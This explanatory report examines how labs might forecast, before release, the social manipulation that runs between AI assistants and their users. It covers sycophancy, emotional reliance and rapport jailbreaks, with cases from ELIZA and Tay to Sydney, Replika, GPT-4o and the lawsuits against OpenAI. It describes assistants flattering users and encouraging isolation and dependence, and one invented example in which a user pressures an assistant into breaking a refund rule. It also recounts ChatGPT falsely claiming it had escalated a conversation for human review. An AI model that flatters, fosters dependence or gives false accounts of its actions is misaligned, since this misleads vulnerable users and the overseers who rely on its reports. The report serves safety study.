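# Predicting before launch how users will manipulate AI assistants and be manipulated by them

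## What would a lab have to predict before launch?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that runs on a large language model and that a company offers to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week in October 2025. The companies that train these models, usually called labs, release new versions every few months and test each one first. Some tests check for dangerous knowledge or errors. Others check for social manipulation, which means changing what a person or an assistant does through flattery, pressure, deception or attachment instead of honest reasons. A user may talk an assistant out of its rules, and an assistant may mislead a user or make the user attached to it. To prevent either, a lab has to predict what will happen when millions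 of people talk to a model that the public has not yet used.

### How human approval shapes an assistant

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into an assistant. Trainers first tune it on good replies written by people or earlier models. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People show which replies they like by choosing between two of them or by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

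Approval is a useful training signal because people give lower ratings to replies that don't help them. But they may also reward agreement, and a model that learns this becomes sycophantic, telling users what pleases them even when it is false or against their interests. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this worse when agreement is more common among the highest-scoring replies than among the model's replies overall before that training. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30 per cent of its replies before RLHF, but in 50 per cent of the highest-scoring ones. Training towards the score would then make the model endorse the claim more often.

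Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that human ratings favoured the more agreeable reply only weakly, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and 1.5 in another. It found a clear effect from placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

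So a lab has to measure sycophancy in the finished model, tested with whatever information about each user the model will have in the product. The lab cannot determine the level of sycophancy from its training recipe.

### Two directions of manipulation

In a rapport jailbreak, a user gets an assistant to break its rules by building a relationship or applying social pressure over a conversation. In an invented example, an airline's assistant has instructions to refuse refunds on the cheapest fares. A passenger opens with thanks and a joke about the telephone queue. Across twenty messages, the passenger mentions a sick parent, writes that nobody else has listened all week, and asks whether the assistant is really going to hide behind a policy. The assistant refuses twice, apologises, and then grants the refund "just this once", though none of the messages contained a technical trick.

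Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort the pressures that users apply into seven kinds, including flattery, hostility, claims of authority and persistence. A milder form of the pressure used in the rapport jailbreak can also make models abandon correct answers to factual questions. When Yang and colleagues disputed correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the finished versions of their three models gave in at rates between 43 and 68 per cent. Much larger commercial models may resist better, and giving in on a fact is different from breaking a rule.

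In another invented example, the assistant manipulates the user. A student who has just moved to a new city talks to an assistant every night and complains that the neighbours are hard to get to know. The assistant replies that it understands and is always there. A week later the student feels nervous about a party. The assistant suggests that a quiet evening of talking might be nicer and that the others may not see how deeply the student feels things, and the student stays in.

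*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) collects real accounts that come close to this, from people who use AI companions, chatbots that take the part of a friend or partner. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. Another, after a user's parents opposed her going to a concert, suggested that they might not understand how precious such fulfilment was to her. These accounts show what the failure looks like, but companion apps are designed to invite attachment, so we can't assume that general assistants behave the same way. Emotional reliance is unhealthy dependence on an assistant. When labs track it as a failure of the model, they count replies that encourage dependence, exclusivity or manipulation.

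### Four forecasts of rising difficulty

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), separates three predictions a lab can make about a new model: which kinds of failure will appear, whether a known failure will become more or less common, and how common it will be. All three concern the model's replies. A further prediction concerns how weeks of use affect the lives of the people who read those replies. Emotional reliance can illustrate each prediction.

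**Can it happen at all?** A single bad reply shows that a failure is possible, but only if someone tests for it. In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that OpenAI was adding emotional reliance to its standard tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated scoring rated the August version of GPT-5 as compliant with the desired behaviour 50 per cent of the time, and the October version 97 per cent. Both versions therefore showed that the failure was possible. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

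**Will it become more or less common?** A lab can run the old and new models on the same conversations and compare the results. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out, so the direction of change is easier to forecast than the exact rate. The predicted direction can still be wrong. Williams and colleagues recorded 12.6 failures of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. They then used deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with the new model writing the next reply, to forecast a slight fall to 10.6 for its successor, GPT-5.4. The rate after release was 32.1.

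**How common will it be?** Prevalence is how often a failure occurs in production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released model. To forecast it, a lab needs conversations that resemble what users will bring and a grader, a language model instructed to label whether each reply contains a given failure. The grader must be very accurate because failures are rare. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is about one bad reply in 9,400. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, its mistakes alone would produce a rate nearly as high as the forecast.

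**What will it do to people over weeks?** Even a perfect count of replies would not answer this, because a hundred replies to the same lonely person can have a different effect from one reply each to a hundred people. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer put that share of users at 1.2 million people. These figures measure signs of attachment, whereas Williams and colleagues count replies that encourage it, so the two cannot be converted into each other. Neither measure shows whether a user sees fewer friends a month later, or whether the assistant was the cause, since people who are already lonely may seek it out. Only following people over time can answer those questions, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little research of this kind.

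### Capability, tendency and exposure

A forecast of harm must also distinguish three quantities that public debate often confuses. Capability is how well a model can manipulate people when instructed to. Tendency is how often it manipulates people without being asked. Exposure is how many people encounter the behaviour, for how long, and who they are.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows why labs need to measure capability and tendency separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argue with people about public policy, and counted the replies that contained manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or fear. The model used such cues in 30.3 per cent of replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal of persuading the person. Even the lower figure does not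 measure everyday tendency, because an ordinary assistant has no hidden goal. But on policy questions, using more cues did not make the model significantly more persuasive. A lab therefore cannot infer how strongly a model influences people from how often it uses cues, or the reverse.

No single number describes a model's tendency to manipulate, either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent (2026)* reports that rates of manipulation vary widely with the prompt and the scenario, and that models rank differently from one task to the next. A lab that finds its new model the least manipulative in a sales scenario therefore knows little about how the model will behave when users confide in it.

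Users' exposure to harm can change while the model stays the same. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality or take over decisions that rest on the user's own values. They found at least moderate signs in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, against less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. Harm therefore rises if use shifts from programming to personal questions. OpenAI described a similar shift in 2025, when it said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Harm also depends on the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in only 0.076 per cent of them, but at a hundred million conversations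 a day that would be 76,000.

For rapport jailbreaks, a lab would have to predict the same things with the roles reversed: whether the assistant can give in, how readily it does, and how many users will try to make it do so.

### Why social failures are harder to forecast than wrong answers

A grader can check the answer to a sum without knowing who asked. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that this gives research on faulty advice a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is accepting an output that was wrong or harmful. Emotional engagement has no such threshold, because nobody can say how much comfort from a machine is too much. Clinicians who judged individual replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI did not always agree either, reaching the same verdict in 71 to 77 per cent of cases.

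The user also changes in response to the model. Each reply shapes the user's next message, which the model then responds to, so a small difference early on can lead to a very different conversation forty messages later. Sharma and colleagues saw this in the conversations they flagged for distorted beliefs. Typically the user sought confirmation and built on it, and most of the patterns they identified escalated. This feedback can continue after the conversation ends, because a product with a memory carries the user's views into the next session, and the user's thumbs-up may enter the training of the next model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), written after the company withdrew a flattering update that April, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use evolves over time. A test with a fixed list of questions can't measure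 these effects, because its questions don't change in response to the model's replies.

Harm may also build slowly, so a grader that reads one reply may find nothing wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf (2026)* classes emotional dependency as a failure that forms through repeated use, and adds that repeated conversation is enough to produce it, even with an assistant that takes no actions. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recalled companions that kept telling them "I'm here". OpenAI's published example of a *good* reply to a user who prefers AI to people contains the similar line "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". The two messages differ in the conversation that came before and in the rest of the reply, where OpenAI's example steers the user back towards other people.

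Finally, people may like what harms them, so complaints may not warn a lab as they do with most product faults. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict, yet they rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a less flattering model, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings by ordinary users, where conversations with at least moderate signs of risk drew more thumbs-up than average.

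### The forecasting tools

Labs have several ways to predict what will happen after launch. They report many of the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. The simplest method is to give the model a fixed set of difficult prompts and have a grader label the replies. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail before others do. Staff with long experience of a lab's models chat with the new one and judge how it comes across. An A/B test gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest.

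Studies with recruited participants come closer to measuring effects on people. A persuasion experiment records someone's opinion before and after a conversation with the model. A longer trial follows participants through ordinary use. For example, researchers at the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and tracked loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. When studies with people would take too long or cost too much, a lab can use simulated users, which are language models that play the user in a test conversation.

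A model may detect that an artificial conversation is a test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. Deployment simulation reduces this risk by starting from real users' past conversations.

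## Which past failures had someone foreseen?

Labs have used most of these tools on assistants only since the early 2020s. The failures are older, and several came after someone had published a warning or reported a similar case.

### ELIZA and its users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a paper on ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a reply using fixed rules. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so a remark about someone's mother might bring a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw "a certain danger" that people who believed the program understood them might also trust its judgment.

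In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that people reacted to his chatbot ELIZA much more strongly than he had expected. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording conversations with ELIZA to study them, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that even short contact with the program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

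Weizenbaum was running a research project, not launching a product, and he learned that users could become attached to a chatbot only when he saw it happen. A forecast that it was possible would have been enough to prepare him. After 1976, no chatbot designer could treat that possibility as an open question. But his evidence was a few anecdotes, so later developers couldn't tell from it how many users would become attached, or for how long.

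### Tay and its hostile users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day, a group of users got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline. This method was cruder than a rapport jailbreak because users didn't have to build rapport with the bot first.

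Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, described the preparations two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot. It also had a reassuring example in its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

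A similar attack had already succeeded in February 2015, when the website Gawker fed lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* to an automated Coca-Cola campaign on Twitter. The campaign turned them into cheerful pictures and posted them under the company's name. Anyone who remembered this could have guessed that strangers would try the same with Tay, and a few hostile testers could have shown that it would work. Microsoft needed only to find out whether the failure was possible, and it couldn't learn that from XiaoIce's record, because XiaoIce had different users on different platforms.

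### Bing's Sydney persona

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chat assistant, built on an OpenAI model, in its Bing search engine. In long conversations the assistant sometimes took on a moody persona called Sydney, after its internal codename, and quarrelled with users. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

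Microsoft blamed the first week's problems on sessions of 15 or more questions, in which the model could become confused and tended to reflect the user's tone. It also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for social entertainment. On 17 February it limited each session to five exchanges.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Even if that was true, Microsoft had an earlier chance to discover them in a trial. In November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that an assistant called Sydney was rude and dismissive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the post after the launch. The complaint was one post among an unknown number, and it may not concern the model Microsoft released, because the company said it had tested earlier models in India under that codename.

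Still, the complaint described the kind of behaviour that later made the news. Staff could have followed it up by holding long, unfriendly conversations with the new model, which would have shown that the failure was possible. To judge how much the failure mattered, Microsoft would also have had to predict that people would talk to a search engine for two hours.

### Taking a companion away

A developer can also hurt attached users by changing or withdrawing the assistant. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom felt romantically rejected (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues described users' mourning in a 2024 working paper, *Lessons from an App Update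 at Replika AI*. Developers therefore had a documented case of users grieving after an update well before an OpenAI update also caused grief.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on.

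In September 2026, De Freitas and colleagues published a study comparing the two episodes. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT and classified those from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

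Some of the added negativity after GPT-5 may have been ordinary irritation with a new product, but that makes it harder to explain why sadness and anger about loss also rose. The researchers classified language and did not assess anyone clinically, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many people became ill. People who post on these forums are also likely to be heavier users than average. Boles reports that De Freitas expects less extreme reactions from ordinary users but does not expect them to be immune.

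The most useful forecast for OpenAI would have been an estimate of how many people had become attached to GPT-4o and how losing it would affect them. Testing GPT-5's replies could not have produced that estimate. A new model that flatters users less may still distress people who were attached to the more flattering model it replaces. The lab then has to weigh a benefit to future users against a harm to current ones, and a longer transition may reduce the harm.

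### What two labs wrote in 2024

Before those protests, two leading labs had published warnings about attachment to general assistants. In April 2024 Google DeepMind released *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, a book-length report with chapters on manipulation, humanlike assistants and users' relationships with them. It warned that an assistant might harm its user directly, hold back the user's personal development or exploit emotional dependence. It also warned that a company might let people come to rely on a product without committing itself to their needs. GPT-4o's users complained of something close to this 16 months later.

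OpenAI's warning drew on its own tests. More than 100 outside red teamers tried versions of GPT-4o between March and June 2024. In the last of four phases, 65 of them held live voice conversations in the iPhone app. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports that some early testers used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These cases seemed benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to study how they might develop over longer periods.

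OpenAI also said that a humanlike voice could increase misplaced trust. An assistant's ability to complete tasks and remember personal details would make it an attractive product, but could also encourage dependence. Its company might benefit lonely people but lead others to neglect healthy relationships. OpenAI promised to study emotional reliance further, with a more varied group of users.

In the GPT-4o System Card, OpenAI described users' emotional dependence on the model and promised to study it further, but gave no rate for it and no threshold that would have delayed a release. OpenAI had both for persuasion. It set the thresholds in advance, tested the voice model on more than 3,800 people, and gave persuasion a formal risk rating. The warning about dependence also came too late to affect the launch of the text version of GPT-4o, which had been public since May.

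OpenAI began research on the subject, including work with the MIT Media Lab, but was not yet using that research in release decisions in the spring of 2025. The test set described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* came with the October update, 14 months after the company published the testers' farewell.

### The lawsuits and their present status

Families have since alleged much more serious harms than sad farewells, and courts have decided very few of their claims. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI's app lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that its chatbots drew her son into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

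Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, co-wrote an early warning in Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA, one of Google's first conversational language models. The paper cautioned that people might ascribe a personality to such systems, which created a risk of deception or manipulation. But it described only what might happen, and the founders couldn't learn from it what their company most needed to know, which was how months of conversation would affect a troubled teenager.

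The judge in the Garcia case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). That ruling did not establish that the allegations are true. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and other suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

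Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company kept operating while it looked for a buyer. Forty attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and users' private conversations in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that a state investigation had identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

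Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

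Both sides could be right about the messages they cite, because an assistant can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies in between. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. Microsoft had found a similar weakness in Sydney two and a half years earlier. So a lab had good reason to test whether its safeguards would still work in a long conversation, whatever a court decides about Adam Raine's death.

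In *Order Re* (3 February 2026), a judge of the Superior Court of California joined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The order decided only that the cases were complex and suitable for coordination, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed. The petition for coordination alleges that ChatGPT fostered dependence through stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. OpenAI had linked memory and humanlike conversation to dependence in its 2024 system card. That helps the families argue that the company could foresee dependence, but they still have to prove that the dependence happened and caused the harm.

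By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If the family's account is right, this happened about six months after OpenAI added its tests for emotional reliance and mental health, so foreseeing a failure and testing for it does not guarantee that the next model will avoid it.

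Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims. They also allege that it worked to manipulate users and make them dependent, and cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Allan Brooks, one of the people suing OpenAI, gave his full ChatGPT transcripts to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, so the public evidence about his case does not depend on his complaint. The transcripts contain more than a million words and cover nearly a month in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering April update. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler describes how ChatGPT built up the belief that Brooks had discovered critical weaknesses in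 the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT encouraged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it had, and later said the case had been marked for human review as "a high-severity incident". Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and another gave general advice about errors in ChatGPT's answers.

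The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised the possibility of such a case two years earlier, when he asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was conjecturing and had no count of cases. By the spring of 2025, however, OpenAI had graders that could detect some of the behaviour. It had published a set of them with the MIT Media Lab in March. When Adler ran OpenAI's safety tooling over the transcripts, it repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. In a sample of 200, the graders marked more than 85 per cent as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks.

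A forecast of how common such replies were might still have missed Brooks, because one person's conversation hardly changes the average among hundreds of millions of users, and a random sample of replies would rarely include it. Applying the same graders to each user's conversations over several weeks would have made a run of flagged replies stand out. His case therefore called for a forecast of how prolonged use affects people, supported by monitoring after release. The transcripts contain what ChatGPT wrote to him, but we can't tell from them whether he would have developed a similar belief without it.

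### Do the warnings look prescient only in hindsight?

Anyone who searches backwards from a failure will nearly always find a warning, because people publish so many. Few go back to count the warnings that came to nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. When it released the model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. DeepMind's 2024 report covers so many risks, from privacy to the environment, that it would be surprising if none had materialised.

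Of three social worries in OpenAI's 2024 system card, only the one about attachment is supported by a substantial record of incidents. Red teamers also feared that false information would persuade people more when a voice delivered it. In OpenAI's experiment, the voice model was less persuasive than humans: conversations with it shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with a human did, and its audio clips 78 per cent as much as human recordings. OpenAI also suggested that an assistant which lets users interrupt it at any time might change how people treat each other, but no known incident supports this.

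The objection is much weaker where the warning was a report of something that had already happened. The Coca-Cola campaign had repeated Hitler's words, a Sydney trial had produced a complaint, Replika's users had grieved, and a tester had said goodbye to GPT-4o. A developer only had to assume that a similar product might produce a similar result. Some such reports will not predict a later failure, but a lab can test a warning without believing it. OpenAI recruited thousands of people to test the concern that AI voices could be persuasive. Its later test for emotional reliance needed a set of difficult conversations and an automatic grader, both of which it could have built much sooner.

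Hindsight can make the warnings seem to have predicted more than they did. They identified possible failures, but none estimated how often a failure would occur, whether the next model would make it more common, or how many people would be harmed. Someone who had read all of them in January 2025 would have had good reason to test assistants for dependence, but no basis for predicting the number of lawsuits or the scale of the protests over GPT-4o.

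### The cases compared

| Case | Earlier warning or precedent | Developer's preparation | What happened | Forecast that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 1966 | None for a chatbot; Weizenbaum's own warning came with the paper | None; a research program | Users confided in a simple program and credited it with understanding | Whether attachment could happen at all |
| Tay, 2016 | Coca-Cola's automated campaign, 2015 | Filters, user studies and stress tests | Coordinated users made it post abuse within a day | Whether hostile users could turn it |
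| Bing's Sydney, 2023 | A user's complaint in November 2022, perhaps about an older model | Trials of earlier models in India | Hostile and amorous replies in long chats | Whether long chats could go wrong, and how many people would have them |
| Replika, 2023 | Weizenbaum on attachment; nothing specific to updates | Not publicly known | Users grieved after the app removed erotic roleplay | What a sudden change would do to attached users |
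| Character.AI, sued in 2024 | The LaMDA paper, 2022 | Not publicly known | Alleged: chatbots contributed to a teenager's suicide; settlement agreed in January 2026, no verdict | What months of use would do to vulnerable minors |
| Raine, sued in 2025 | Sydney's long chats; OpenAI's 2024 system card | Safeguards that worked best in short exchanges | Alleged: ChatGPT coached a teenager towards suicide; OpenAI denies causing the death, case pending | Whether safeguards would hold in long conversations |
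| Allan Brooks, May 2025 | Østergaard's 2023 article; OpenAI's 2024 system card | Research on emotional reliance, not yet part of release decisions | Transcripts show ChatGPT reinforcing a delusion for weeks | What weeks of agreement would do to a user |
| GPT-4o withdrawal, August 2025 | Replika; DeepMind's 2024 report | Tests of the new model's replies | Protests and expressions of grief; OpenAI restored the model for subscribers | How many users were attached, and how they would take the loss |

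## Why did testing not stop the April 2025 GPT-4o update?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people too much. Unlike most of the developers in the earlier cases, OpenAI had tested the model in several ways, and some of its staff had noticed something wrong before launch. On 2 May it published a detailed account of those tests, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a system outage. Journalists later reported what employees remembered.

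### The update and its tests

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and tested the resulting model. The April changes involved user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things, and one added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the reward signals. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If several changes each make a model slightly more agreeable, each can pass a test that the combined model would fail.

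Offline evaluations, one of the four parts of the release process, used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track its progress. It had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new features, and it mentioned none for the April update in its account.

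In spot checks that OpenAI called "vibe checks", some experienced staff said the new version felt slightly off. Finally, an A/B test recorded users' ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the model.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the last two steps in more detail. It reports that OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful of candidates. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

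OpenAI, however, says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. The two accounts may both be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection to the launch, but no public document settles the matter. Both accounts agree that OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well.

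### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", and users soon complained that it called them geniuses. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

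By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

After withdrawing HH, the April update, OpenAI restored a version it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, an update from late March. GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's conversations took place after the rollback, so withdrawing HH had not ended the problem.

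### Why users' approval could not reveal the problem

If 55 per cent of users in an A/B test prefer the new model's replies, the new model may be more useful, or it may flatter people more. Either could produce this result, so the result gives no reason to favour one explanation over the other. A larger test would measure the percentage more precisely but would not show why users preferred the new model.

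OpenAI had also trained the model on the kind of approval it later measured in testing, which made those results a weaker check. If a lab rewards thumbs-up ratings in training and then counts them in the test, a good result shows that the training worked but not what else the model learned.

This reliance on approval began well before April. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, according to a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models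 and pick the better one. The gap showed that people were rewarding something other than better reasoning, perhaps partly clearer or friendlier writing, and OpenAI could have investigated what it was.

Return visits are just as ambiguous. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return to an assistant they have come to depend on, so a lab that treats daily use purely as a sign of quality will count some emotional reliance as success.

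Users liked the model in the A/B test, but many objected to it within a weekend. One possible reason is that an A/B test averages quick reactions to single replies. A compliment may please someone the first time but seem absurd once every idea gets one. Another is that the public complaints came from a minority with strong views, while most users went on enjoying the flattery. OpenAI has not published the data that would show which explanation is right. Either way, it learned of the failure from complaints by people who could explain what bothered them. Ratings and complaints are much less likely to expose flattery that people believe than flattery crude enough to annoy them.

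A test for sycophancy needs a standard that does not depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, a tester could show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A model that praises the plan only when it is presented as the user's is sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on its own when it released HH.

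### A failure of prediction or of decision?

OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", and a good deal of evidence suggests that the decision was at fault. The company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. According to the *Journal* report that Low reposted, some employees had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, despite its public promises of "rigorous measurement".

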